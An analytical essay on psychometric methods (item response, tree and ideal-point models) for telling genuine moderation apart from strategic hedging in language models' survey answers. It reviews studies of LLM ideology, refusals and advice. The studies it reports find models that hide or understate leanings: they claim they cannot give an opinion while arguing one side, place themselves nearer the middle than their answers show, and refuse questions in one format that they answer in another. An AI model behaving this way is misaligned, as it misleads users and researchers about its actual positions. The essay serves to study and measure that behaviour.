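### From a position to an answer

The two-parameter model, a widely used version, handles questions with two possible answers, such as agree and disagree:

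probability of agreeing = exp(a × (θ − b)) / (1 + exp(a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the respondent's position, for example how permissive they are about divorce. The difficulty, b, is the position at which a respondent is as likely to agree as to disagree. "Divorce is acceptable after violence" has a low difficulty because even fairly strict people agree with it. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the statement separates people on either side of that point. A respondent one unit above the difficulty agrees 73% of the time if the discrimination is 1, and 88% of the time if it is 2.

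*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the scale has no natural zero or unit. Researchers therefore have to choose them, and they often set the respondents' average position to 0. A position of 0 then means average for the group, which isn't necessarily moderate.

The generalized partial credit model extends this to ordered answers. Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger (2026), in *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*, explain it in a tutorial for psychologists. If the answers on a five-point scale are numbered from 0 to 4, each has a score:

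score of answer k = a × (k × θ − sum of the first k thresholds)

probability of answer k = exp(score of answer k) / sum of exp(score) over all five answers

The thresholds are the positions at which two neighbouring answers are equally likely. Suppose they are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the discrimination is 1. A respondent at 0 then chooses the midpoint 40% of the time and each end 5% of the time. A respondent at 1.5 chooses the midpoint 15% of the time and each of the top two answers 41% of the time. This model has no parameter for avoidance, so every midpoint answer counts as evidence of a moderate position.

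### Two language models that both average 3

Suppose two language models answer 20 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Model A answers 3 on eighteen of them, 2 on one and 4 on one. Model B answers 2 on ten and 4 on ten. Both sets of answers total 60, an average of 3. If all the statements have the same discrimination, the partial credit model gives both the same position, because its estimate then depends only on the total.

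Tree models can distinguish them. Böckenholt described such models in 2012, as did De Boeck and Partchev (2012), in *IRTrees*. They split each answer into a series of yes/no steps. On a five-point scale, the first step is whether the respondent chooses the midpoint, the second is which side they take, and the third is whether they go to the end of the scale. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of each answer:

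- probability of 3 = m
- probability of 4 = (1 − m) × s × (1 − e)
- probability of 5 = (1 − m) × s × e

In these formulas, m is the probability of choosing the midpoint, s is the probability of agreeing if the respondent takes a side, and e is the probability of choosing the end of the scale on that side. For answers 1 and 2, (1 − s) replaces s. Each step has its own two-parameter model, and *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) notes that most tree models also describe the respondent by a separate number at each step. A respondent can therefore have both a strong tendency towards the midpoint and a separate leaning to one side.

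| Step | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses the midpoint | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Agrees, when it takes a side | 1 of 2 | 10 of 20 |
| Goes to the end, when it takes a side | 0 of 2 | 0 of 20 |

When they take a side, models A and B each agree half the time, but A's rate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 99%, compared with 27% to 73% for B, so A's average of 3 is almost no evidence of which way it leans.

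B may not be balanced either. Suppose ten of the statements are permissive about divorce and the other ten are strict, and so reverse-keyed. If B answered 4 to every permissive statement and 2 to every strict one, it leans consistently permissive, and its raw average is 3 only because the two sets are worded in opposite directions. Recoding the strict statements would turn all its answers into 4s. The same recoding would help little with A. Even if both of its committed answers were permissive, choosing at random would produce that result one time in four.

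De Boeck and Partchev also cover trees for missing responses, so the first step could be whether a language model states any position at all, rather than whether it chooses the midpoint. Refusals and "it depends" would count as avoidance.

### A study of avoidance and ideology

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, used much the same approach to test for political bias. They wrote 105 statements about American economic and social issues, including taxes, welfare, divorce, abortion, immigration and guns, and revised them after review by eight experts and peers. They tested six models: ChatGPT 3.5, Meta's small Llama 3.2-1B, and a liberal and a conservative version of each. They made the partisan versions by training the originals on at most a few dozen examples and adding a system prompt, a standing instruction about which values to reflect.

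Each language model responded to every statement 105 times in its own words. Another language model, Mistral Small, sorted the responses into "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree", "strongly disagree" and "prefer not to answer". Wachter and colleagues first used a two-parameter model to analyze whether a response avoided the question. They then fitted a generalized partial credit model to the degree of agreement in the remaining responses.

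| Model | Responses that avoided the question |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.6% |
| Liberal ChatGPT | 0.4% |
| Conservative ChatGPT | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 55.0% |
| Liberal Llama | 3.5% |
| Conservative Llama | 12.6% |

The first statistical model had an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.864, and the second had an R² of 0.896. The statement preferring economic growth to economic equality best separated avoidant responses from the others. Statements about universal state-funded healthcare and about whether the free market serves the greater good best separated left from right. On the resulting scale, both original language models fell between their liberal and conservative versions.

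Earlier studies required models to choose a degree of agreement, and one found that ChatGPT leaned towards left-libertarian and pro-environmental views. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models, ChatGPT in particular, are much less biased than such studies suggest, because the models mostly decline to take a side.

That conclusion holds for what users of these two models would have seen when asking open questions, but it doesn't show that the models had no leaning. ChatGPT took a side on only about eight of the 105 statements in an average run, so its ideology score depends on very few answers, perhaps to the least controversial statements. A model can also score between two deliberately partisan versions and still lean to one side. If ChatGPT avoids most questions but leans left when it has to choose, it fits the definition of hedging. Wachter and colleagues didn't put the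 same statements to the models in a format that forced a choice, so their data can't show whether this is the case.

The study also can't separate a moderate view from an avoided answer, because its categories include no middle option. Wachter and colleagues left one out deliberately. They cite research showing that people choose a middle option for several reasons, including indecision and reluctance to reveal an attitude, and that offering one on polarising topics makes answers less valid. But without one, a response that defends a compromise on abortion has to count as mild agreement, mild disagreement or avoidance. A balanced account of both sides, which the researchers consider the ideal response to an ideological question, could fall into the same category as a refusal.

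The difficulties at the avoidance step indicate which statements models tend to avoid, but the paper interprets them inconsistently. By its formula, models more readily avoid statements with low difficulties. The lowest values belong to statements about enforcing God's laws, banning assault rifles, admitting migrants and allowing abortion after a crime. The highest include the statements that greater equality could help to solve social problems and that the state should ensure healthcare for children. Avoidance therefore seems to increase with the sensitivity of the topic. The paper's text, however, describes high values as a sign of sensitivity, which would make children's healthcare more sensitive than abortion. The formula's interpretation is more plausible, but the pattern largely reflects Llama's behaviour, since ChatGPT avoided nearly everything and the partisan versions avoided very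 little.

Both original models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

### Moderate positions also lead to midpoints

In the usual five-point tree, the first step depends only on the respondent's tendency to choose the midpoint. *Investigating Heterogeneity in Response Strategies* points out that people also choose the midpoint because they hold a moderate view. The tree would score such a person as having a strong midpoint habit.

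Meiser and colleagues analysed answers from 477 people to eight statements about how well they monitor and understand their own thinking, on a six-point scale. Their tree model split each answer into three steps: whether the person agreed or disagreed, whether they chose the mildest answer on that side, and, if not, whether they chose the most extreme. They let both the person's position and their response style affect the last two steps. For one of the two traits, the average discrimination, which measures how strongly a step depends on the person's position, was 2.96 at the first step, 2.02 at the second and 1.32 at the third. People's positions therefore substantially affected whether they gave a mild answer. The researchers advise caution about the differences between steps, because a person's reactions to a particular statement can carry over from one step to the next.

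This solution doesn't transfer directly to a five-point tree that starts with the midpoint. In a two-parameter model, the probability of choosing the midpoint can only rise or only fall as the position rises, but it should be highest for people in the middle.

The partial credit model works better because it already makes the midpoint most likely for moderate positions. Meiser and colleagues extend it to include response styles. The simplest version adds each respondent's midpoint tendency to the score of the middle answer. With the thresholds used earlier, a respondent at 1.5 with a midpoint tendency of 2 chooses the midpoint 57% of the time, compared with 15% without that tendency. A respondent at 0 with a tendency of about 0.7 does so equally often. The model can distinguish the two by their non-midpoint answers, since 97% of the first respondent's are on the permissive side, while the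 second's are split evenly.

The objection can therefore be answered if the respondent chooses something other than the midpoint often enough. Model A did so on only two of 20 statements, so its position and its tendency to choose the midpoint would remain very uncertain under any of these item response models.

The extended model usually assumes that the tendency to choose the midpoint is equally strong for every statement. Like the simple midpoint indices, it works best when a questionnaire covers several subjects. It is therefore suited to detecting a general habit of choosing the middle, but not to detecting hedging that occurs only on sensitive topics such as abortion. Researchers can let the tendency vary by topic, but they then need enough committed answers about abortion itself, and a language model that hedges on abortion gives few.

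Lopsided answers, like those on bribery, cause a different problem. Merhof, Böhm and Meiser (2023), in *Separation of Traits and Extreme Response Style in IRTree Models*, simulated people whose answers depended only on their positions, then analysed the data with a tree model that included a tendency towards extreme answers. The results showed such a tendency even though none existed. The more lopsided the answers, the more of the variation in people's positions the model attributed to response style. Letting both position and style affect the later steps reduced the error. The simulations concerned extreme answers, but they are a good reason to be cautious about an estimated midpoint habit when nearly all the other answers are on one side.

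*What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) objects that in a tree, the probability of a given answer can depend on all of the respondent's separate tendencies, so a respondent with a higher position doesn't necessarily give higher answers. A tree can still describe which side a respondent takes, but the extended partial credit model is a better choice for a researcher who wants one ordered scale of positions.

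### Moderates can reject both sides

All these models assume that the more permissive someone is, the more likely they are to agree with a permissive statement. That holds for statements at either extreme of a debate but not for moderate ones. Someone who would allow divorce on request will disagree with the statement "Divorce is acceptable only after a couple have tried for a year to solve their problems," and so will someone who would allow it only after violence.

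Ideal-point models handle this by making agreement depend on the distance between the respondent and the statement. In one simple version, where d is the statement's position:

probability of agreeing = exp(2 − (θ − d)²) / (1 + exp(2 − (θ − d)²))

Suppose the strict statement (only after violence) is at −2, the middle one (only after a year of trying) is at 0, and the permissive one (whenever either partner wants it) is at 2. A moderate at 0 agrees with the middle statement 88% of the time and with each of the others 12%. The table shows how this might look on a five-point scale.

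| Respondent | Strict statement | Middle statement | Permissive statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds a moderate view | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Always chooses the midpoint | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Holds a permissive view and states it | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds a permissive view but endorses the compromise | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Without the middle statement, the calculation with reversed statements would count the moderate's two 2s as a bias towards low numbers, even though the moderate answered both statements according to their content.

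In the example with two models, B could be the more moderate one even though it chooses the midpoint less often. If ten of the 20 statements were one-sided and ten expressed compromises, a moderate could easily produce B's ten 2s and ten 4s. A's eighteen 3s would be harder to explain as a moderate view, because a moderate should have agreed with the compromises.

Ordinary models fail to describe moderates. To fix this, researchers need to include statements that express moderate positions and use a statistical model that allows respondents to reject a statement because their view lies on either side of it. This also helps distinguish genuine pluralism from strategic hedging. Merhof's dissertation includes an article, written with Meiser, on a tree framework that combines ideal-point and ordinary response processes. The World Values Survey's questions about what is justifiable include no moderate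 statements, so values researchers would have to write their own.

A language model trained to avoid controversy might endorse compromises because they offend few people. This method can't detect that, as the last row of the table shows, because the model's answers would be identical to a sincere moderate's.

### Six models are not 630 respondents

Wachter and colleagues followed a rule of thumb that calls for at least five respondents per statement, or 525 for 105 statements. They reached 630 by counting each of the 105 runs of each model as a respondent. But runs of the same model aren't independent the way people in a random sample are.

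A standard formula for clustered samples shows how much this can matter:

effective sample size = number of runs / (1 + (runs per model − 1) × share of variation that lies between models)

If 90% of the variation in responses lies between models, 630 runs give about as much information as seven independent respondents. Even if the share is only 10%, they give about as much as 55. More runs would show each model's randomness more precisely, but not how other models would behave. The six models also aren't independent of one another, since they come from only two original models, and the researchers built four of them to be partisan.

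This makes the good fit of the two statistical models less impressive. Four language models usually or almost always took a side and ChatGPT almost never did, so any statement on which ChatGPT behaved differently from them would seem to discriminate sharply. The paper plots the discrimination values for avoidance on an axis that runs to 30. At 30, the probability of avoidance rises from 5% to 95% within a fifth of a unit on the latent scale, so the statement does little more than separate two groups.

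Another possibility is to treat personas as the respondents. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) gives each model a range of personas and fits an item response model to their answers. The answers then vary more, but the variation reflects how the model portrays different people, and the personas still share any habits the model has.

A better solution is to estimate the properties of the statements from people's answers and hold them fixed when scoring language models, as *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) does with a human-calibrated scale. With difficulties and thresholds estimated from thousands of people, a researcher could place even a single language model on the scale. Differences between its answers and those the statistical model predicts would show where it behaves unlike a person at the same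 position. This solves the sampling problem for placing one model among people, but claims about how language models in general respond would still need many separately trained models.

Repeating questions within one conversation causes a related problem. Item response models assume that, once we know a respondent's position and response styles, the answer to one statement doesn't help predict the answer to another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Salecha and colleagues in which models' personality answers became up to 1.2 standard deviations more socially desirable as the models received more questions. Asking each question in a new conversation removes this source of dependence.

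### Does a statement work the same way for everyone?

Scoring language models on a human scale assumes measurement invariance, which means that the statements measure the same thing in the same way for models and people. A statement shows differential item functioning if two respondents with the same position but from different groups have different chances of agreeing with it. For example, a language model and a person might be equally permissive about divorce, but the model might avoid one statement because it mentions violence.

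*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains how to test this. A researcher estimates each statement's properties once from people's answers and once from models' answers, then checks whether the two sets of estimates differ significantly. One weaker form of invariance requires each statement to be equally sensitive to the trait in both groups, but allows one group to give higher answers overall. That is enough to compare how strongly answers respond to a change in position, but not to compare average positions.

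Invariance has failed badly when researchers have tested personality questionnaires on language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* summarises a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave a common personality questionnaire to three models. The models agreed with opposite statements, by up to 1.5 points on the scale, and their answers didn't form the five traits that people's do. Cronbach's alpha, the usual check on consistency, still looked acceptable. These findings come from older models and concern personality rather than values, so they suggest only that values surveys may have the same problems.

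Invariance can also fail between languages. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2, the 62 statements of the Political Compass test in English, Spanish and French. They presented each statement four times, always in a new conversation. Four or five of the ten pairs of models reversed order when the language changed from English, though some of the models were already close together. Independent translations gave broadly the same result. Levy Yeyati and colleagues didn't fit an item response model, so they can't tell whether the models' positions changed or the statements worked differently. They cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few differences between five Western European languages, which suggests the problem depends on the questionnaire.

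If only a few statements work differently between the two groups, researchers can identify them and either drop them or estimate their difficulty separately for each group. They then need other statements that work the same way in both groups to place them on the same scale. If the whole pattern of answers differs, as in the personality study, dropping or adjusting statements will not fix the problem. Neither a model's estimated position nor its raw survey answers would then be comparable with a country's, so a flat country similarity profile would not be evidence of either moderation or avoidance.

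## What happens when the neutral option goes, or the question becomes a real decision?

When a model can't choose a neutral option, or has to advise someone with a real problem, it often shows a leaning that didn't appear in its neutral answers. But some forced answers change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the options, which suggests that the model had no underlying leaning.

### What a forced answer can show

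Suppose a model answers 5 on divorce but leans towards the permissive side. That leaning should appear when the model has to choose between "justifiable" and "not justifiable", and when it advises someone in an unhappy marriage. It should also remain when the content stays the same but the order of the options is swapped, or something similar changes. A model with no leaning also has to choose, but its choices should show no pattern or depend on something irrelevant.

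Researchers can check this by asking the same question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and counting how often the model picks the same content both times. A model with a stable leaning does so nearly every time, a model that chooses at random does so half the time, and a model that always takes the first option never does.

Even a perfectly consistent choice doesn't show how strong the leaning is. If a model's position varies a little at random each time it answers, then:

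probability of choosing the permissive side = Φ(leaning / noise)

The leaning is the model's average distance above the midpoint, the noise is the standard deviation of its random variation, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. A leaning of half a point with noise of a quarter of a point gives 98%, and so does a leaning of 3 points with noise of 1.5. On a scale from 1 to 10, a moderate at 6 could look as one-sided as a respondent at 8.5. Forced choice can reveal which side a neutral answer left out, but finding out how firmly the model holds it requires harder trade-offs.

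### Political statements with no middle option

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that whether a language model picks an answer can depend on whether the prompt forces it to. They used the Political Compass test, which offers four answers to each statement, none of them neutral. Of 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models, ten used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested never picked one of the four answers. Even the model that picked one most often, a small Mistral model, didn't do so for about a quarter of the statements.

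The researchers read 100 of these failed answers. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion. It argued for both sides in 63, argued for only one side in 22, and refused outright in six. Only five answers lacked the disclaimer, so in at least 17 of the 22 one-sided answers the model must have argued for one side while saying it couldn't express an opinion.

Pressure to choose affected the models differently. In one prompt, the user would lose their job unless the model picked an option. The GPT-4 models hardly ever complied with any version of the prompt, while GPT-3.5 nearly always did. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences.

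Röttger and colleagues then forced GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to answer under ten almost identical wordings, which differed in details such as whether they asked for the model's "view" or its "thoughts". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. Yet both models' overall results stayed economically left-wing and socially libertarian under every wording. A model can therefore have a fairly stable general leaning without a stable position on many individual questions.

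The answers changed again when the researchers asked for a longer text that took a clear stance, such as a blog post. The majority answer switched from agreeing to disagreeing on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and it never switched the other way. This could reflect a hidden view, but a general tendency to agree in multiple-choice tests, or to disagree in essays, would also explain it, because agreeing is left-wing for some statements and right-wing for others. These models are long out of date, but newer studies still face the same problem.

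### Offering "equal" and "it depends"

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, January 2026) added neutral options instead of removing them. It compared the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models on 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, drawn from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published. A model gives its stated preferences when asked about values in the abstract, while researchers infer its revealed preferences from its choices in concrete situations.

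Stated preferences came from questions about which of two values should generally take priority. Revealed preferences came from the models' choices between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, for example as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each action supported certain values, so the choices produced a second ranking of the 16 values. In some versions of both tasks, the models could also answer that the two options were equal or that it depended.

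When these neutral answers were available, the models chose them in 48.2% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. They differed more on the dilemmas, where the Llama models mostly still chose an action and Mistral's 8B models nearly always gave a neutral answer.

| Neutral answers allowed for abstract values | Neutral answers allowed in dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
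| No | No | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Yes | No | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Yes | Yes | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced choices can impose decisive preferences on models that may have none. The first two rows of the table support this conclusion. If the neutral answers had hidden firm priorities, the abstract ranking should have predicted the models' choices in the dilemmas better once the neutral option was removed. It predicted them worse, as we would expect if many of the forced answers were noise.

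The third row is weaker evidence. The rankings leave out neutral answers, so a model that mostly says "it depends" is ranked on its few decisions, which makes a low correlation unsurprising. The study also has little bearing on divorce or religion. "It depends" is a sensible answer when asked whether privacy matters more than truthfulness, and many people would give it.

### Abstaining and still leaning

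*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, June 2026), a study of social bias, found instead that models look much more evenhanded when they judge one person at a time than when they compare two. For example, a model might be asked whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, or whether it should hire Mary or James. When the prompt gave no information that would justify preferring either, the models usually showed a stronger preference in the comparisons. The difference disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer.

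The researchers measured the preference as a gap, the percentage of choices for one group or stereotype minus the percentage for its opposite. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would have a gap of zero. They then added a third option, "Prefer not to answer", and recalculated the gap using only the answers in which a model still chose a side. The table shows the results for gender in their ten main models.

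| Test | Use of the neutral option | Models whose gap fell by 5 points or more | Models whose gap rose by 5 points or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotyped statements (StereoSet) | 0.4–19.6% | 0 | 1 |
| Stereotyped statements (RedditBias) | 0.5–43.6% | 0 | 4 |
| Ambiguous situations (BBQ) | 80.5–99.7% | 9 | 0 |
| Who should get an advantage (DiscrimEvalGen) | 38.4–98.0% | 4 | 2 |
| Who made a toxic remark (DecodingTrust) | 0–84.0% | 0 | 3 |

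Marcuzzi and colleagues call the effect of the neutral option marginal and report that it rarely changed the gap by more than 5 points. In their own figures, however, the gap changed by at least 5 points in 23 of the 50 cases. "Marginal" is a fair description of the effect on StereoSet, but the models seldom chose the neutral option there, so it had little chance to change the gap.

Models used the neutral option most in the ambiguous situations, and their remaining answers there became more balanced. Qwen3.6-35B had a gap of 34 points when it had to choose. With the neutral option, it abstained 95% of the time and the gap in its other answers was 5 points, so most of its leaning was on the questions where it now abstained. This fits the definition of hedging, although a gap of 34 points is only a split of 67 to 33. When asked who had made a toxic remark, however, Qwen3.5-27B abstained 84%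 of the time and its gap rose from 45 to 63 points.

Models sometimes wrote that they were choosing at random. Marcuzzi and colleagues found these answers with a keyword search, then checked whether the model picked the same group when the options were swapped. It did so more than 55% of the time in 45 of the 50 combinations of model and test, which indicates a real preference. In the other five, the figure was below 45%, so the model tended to follow the order of the options. Some newer models were better at answering randomly when instructed to. With that instruction, Qwen3.6-35B had a gap of 3 points on RedditBias, compared with 63 for Llama 3.1 70B.

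These results don't refute Mahajan and colleagues. A model's training data probably contains far more text linking men with aggression than text ranking privacy against truthfulness, so the model has more to draw on when forced to answer a question about men and aggression. A model could also guess that a man made a toxic remark without valuing men less, because the guess is a prediction about the world.

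### A coin flip for a kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which of two patients should get the only available kidney, a choice that people find hard. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependent family members. When flipping a coin was also an option, people chose it in nearly all the scenarios, while models chose it in very few. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than any other model, but still much less often than people did.

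The wording of the option made little difference. The researchers replaced the coin flip with statements that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the two were too similar, or that the model needed more information. Models rarely chose any of them.

It is unclear why models so often answered "it depends" about abstract values but almost always picked a patient when allocating a kidney. Asking for more information would have postponed the decision, as "it depends" does, although flipping a coin would have made one. The detailed descriptions of the patients may have made it easier to choose. The models in the kidney study were also older, and they could see their previous answers, which may have made them more likely to keep choosing. Without that history, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin flip every time for two of the pairs.

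Swapping the order of the patients' descriptions changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient in about a third of the 14 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none. All the changes came in scenarios where the patients had different numbers of dependents. The models' preferences for younger patients and lighter drinkers were otherwise stable, but some models had no settled view on dependents and chose according to that order.

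The study also measured the strength of the preferences by making the patients' characteristics conflict. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of that patient's drinking or health, while people generally favoured the young but made exceptions. Even these priorities could depend on the format. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when their earlier answers were in the context, but showed the reverse order when they weren't.

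Decisiveness isn't pluralism either. People chose the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models with reported figures did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. Training four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions made them flip the coin more often, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. Training can therefore bring a model's rate of hesitation close to that of people without teaching it which cases people hesitate over.

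### Claude's answers to the World Values Survey

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of survey answers with advice. The constitution is the written set of principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Pourdavood chose 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ widely, covering morality, gender, religion, tolerance, politics and the economy. Claude Sonnet 4 answered each one five times as a survey question and also received each as a request for advice. For example, it rated homosexuality from 1 to 10 in the survey version, and in the advice version it advised a parent whose 19-year-old son had just come out and whose family disagreed about how to respond.

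Sonnet refused to answer 14.9% of the time across all repetitions of the 55 survey questions, but was otherwise very consistent. It gave at least two usable answers to 47 of the questions, and on 40 of those it gave the same answer every time. Its answers on divorce were the least stable, at 10, 7, 7, 7 and 10. Its answers were much closer to some countries' than to others', with a correlation of 0.86 with Germany's and 0.28 with Libya's.

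On 31 of the 47 questions, Sonnet's answers fell outside the range of averages for all 90 countries in the data.

| Question | Claude Sonnet 4 | Range of country averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (1–10) | 10 | 1.12–9.02 |
| Is sex before marriage justifiable? (1–10) | 10 | 1.12–8.83 |
| Is the death penalty justifiable? (1–10) | 1 | 1.67–7.18 |
| Do men make better political leaders? (4 = strongly disagree) | 4 | 1.73–3.69 |

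Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds. That is true of national averages, but many individuals hold them, including more than a third of Americans in the case of homosexuality. A country can average 10 only if everyone in it answers 10, so a single respondent who picks the end of the scale will usually fall outside the range of national averages. The results still show that on most contested questions this model didn't keep to the middle of the scale.

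The paper overstates the pattern when it reports that Sonnet took the most permissive position on every moral question not framed around harm, because it also reports that Sonnet rated both casual sex and prostitution 5. Those middle answers were unusually unstable. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated casual sex 7, although the two models' answers differed by only 0.41 points on average. Sonnet rated prostitution 7 when Pourdavood removed the instruction that introduced the survey. Two questions can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a model's middle answers should be retested more than its firm ones.

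### Refusing without permission to answer

Without the instruction to choose the option that best represented its view, Sonnet's refusal rate rose from 14.9% to 44.4%. Sonnet still answered 33 of the questions, and its answers correlated at 0.98 with those it had given before. It now refused every time on another 19 questions that it had answered at least once with the instruction.

Many of the new refusals concerned religion or which groups the respondent would not want as neighbours. With the instruction, Sonnet had given the most tolerant answer to all eight questions about neighbours. Refusing in one format and answering definitely in another fits the definition of hedging. Pourdavood concludes that the instruction permits the model to state positions it already has.

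That reading is plausible, but the correlation of 0.98 can't confirm it, because it covers only the questions Sonnet answered both times. On the other questions, the instruction may have produced the answer. Sonnet's refusals also had an innocent explanation, since a language model has no neighbours. Some refusals included the remark that the survey seemed designed for humans.

### Balanced advice that leans

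Sonnet's advice was seldom neutral. Pourdavood collected 715 replies, 660 to users who named a country and 55 to users who didn't. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4 classified 61.4% of them as balanced with a lean, 29.8% as directive (a clear recommendation), 5.3% as purely balanced, 3.5% as deferring to the user's own culture or values, and none as refusals.

| Topic | Deferring | Purely balanced | Balanced with a lean | Directive |
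| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender and family | 0.0% | 3.3% | 16.5% | 80.2% |
| Tolerance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.3% | 58.7% |
| Politics | 1.5% | 12.3% | 65.4% | 20.8% |
| Religion and values | 3.8% | 9.2% | 69.2% | 17.7% |
| Morality | 8.5% | 2.3% | 76.2% | 13.1% |
| The economy | 5.4% | 3.1% | 82.3% | 9.2% |

Two-thirds of the replies gave several points of view, but nearly all of those still favoured one side. Softened wording was most common on the economy and on moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia, and least common on gender.

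Using Claude to judge Claude could build the model's own assumptions into the coding. A human coder checked 40 replies and agreed with the type Claude had assigned in 39 of them. This suggests the coding was accurate, although Pourdavood notes that the coder and the model may share a Western outlook. Claude also placed each reply on the original survey scale, but never scored one above 9 on the ten-point scales, which may have made the advice look slightly milder than it was.

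Comparing the survey answers with the advice question by question would best reveal hedging, but the paper doesn't do this. It therefore can't show whether Sonnet gave permissive advice about prostitution after rating it 5.

### Advice to users in different countries

Naming the user's country made almost no difference. Pourdavood added a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" for each of 12 countries. The coded position changed by about a tenth of a standard deviation on average, and the change wasn't statistically significant for any country. The mix of directive and balanced replies also stayed about the same, so Sonnet did not defer more to users in Egypt or Nigeria than to users in Sweden.

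An average like this can hide real changes, because a move towards traditional values raises the score on some of these scales and lowers it on others. Counting individual changes avoids that problem. The coded position stayed the same in 75% of 545 comparisons. When it changed, it moved towards the named country's views 60% of the time, which is a weak sign of adaptation.

Other models lean in their advice too. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) posed ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as users in ten countries. None of the 840 replies was a refusal. Two other language models rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how far it favoured the individual over the family or community. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the user's country. The gap was largest, at 1.85 points, for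 a woman deciding about her career after marriage. On whether to challenge a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey answers.

Unlike Pourdavood, Jeripity Venkata found that naming the country changed the advice considerably, shifting it 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations towards the family or community. The study compared each country with a single set of English prompts that it assigned to the United States, so the figures partly reflect differences between countries as well as the effect of the label. The two studies also used different models, dilemmas and scales. Advice could become somewhat more family-minded without moving a whole point on a four-point survey question.

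The evidence doesn't yet show that Claude's leaning comes from its constitution. Pourdavood tested only Claude models, and GPT-5.4's advice was about as individualist as Claude's. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is also newer than both models Pourdavood tested.

### Answers after reasoning

Asking a model to reason first also tests whether a quick neutral answer holds up. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) gave ten older models questions on 20 topics and always let them answer "neutral" or refuse. They scored how far the answers were from neutral on a scale of 0 to 1, counting refusals as neutral. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, and Qwen 2.5 72B's rose from 0.36 to 0.54. The score of Llama 3.3 70B, the most opinionated model, fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

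After a little reasoning, then, GPT-4o and Qwen took sides on some questions they had answered neutrally. But the score ignores direction, so a model that became more opinionated could have been taking opposite sides on related questions. GPT-4o did become slightly less consistent within topics.

Models were consistently one-sided on women's rights, gay rights and the environment, and consistently neutral on religion. On free speech and competition, they took strong positions, but the direction varied from question to question. An average near the middle would therefore reflect opposing strong positions on free speech, but neutrality on religion.

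Kour and colleagues also asked the models directly which side of each debate they were closer to. The models often placed themselves nearer the middle than their answers to the detailed questions did, and especially understated how progressive those answers were. Hedging would produce this pattern, but a language model wrote the detailed questions and nobody tested them on people, so some of the difference could come from slanted wording.

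Reasoning can also strengthen a leaning, or even create one. In Marcuzzi and colleagues' comparisons, gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 85 points on toxic remarks when it reasoned first and a gap of 3 in the opposite direction when it answered at once. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the quick answers were unbiased, since a model that picks by position also scores close to zero. When the researchers repeated some tests with 54 versions of the prompt, reasoning made the preferences more stable. The preferences are therefore less likely to be noise, but they may have formed only during the reasoning.

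### Does advice measure the same thing as the survey?

Someone can believe that divorce is rarely justifiable and still advise a friend to leave a miserable marriage. A survey question asks for a general moral judgment, while an adviser has to consider what the person wants, what the law allows and what could go wrong. Advisers also often try to respect the person's choice, even when they disagree with it. A model that follows this norm would give advice that looks individualist even if it had no view on divorce.

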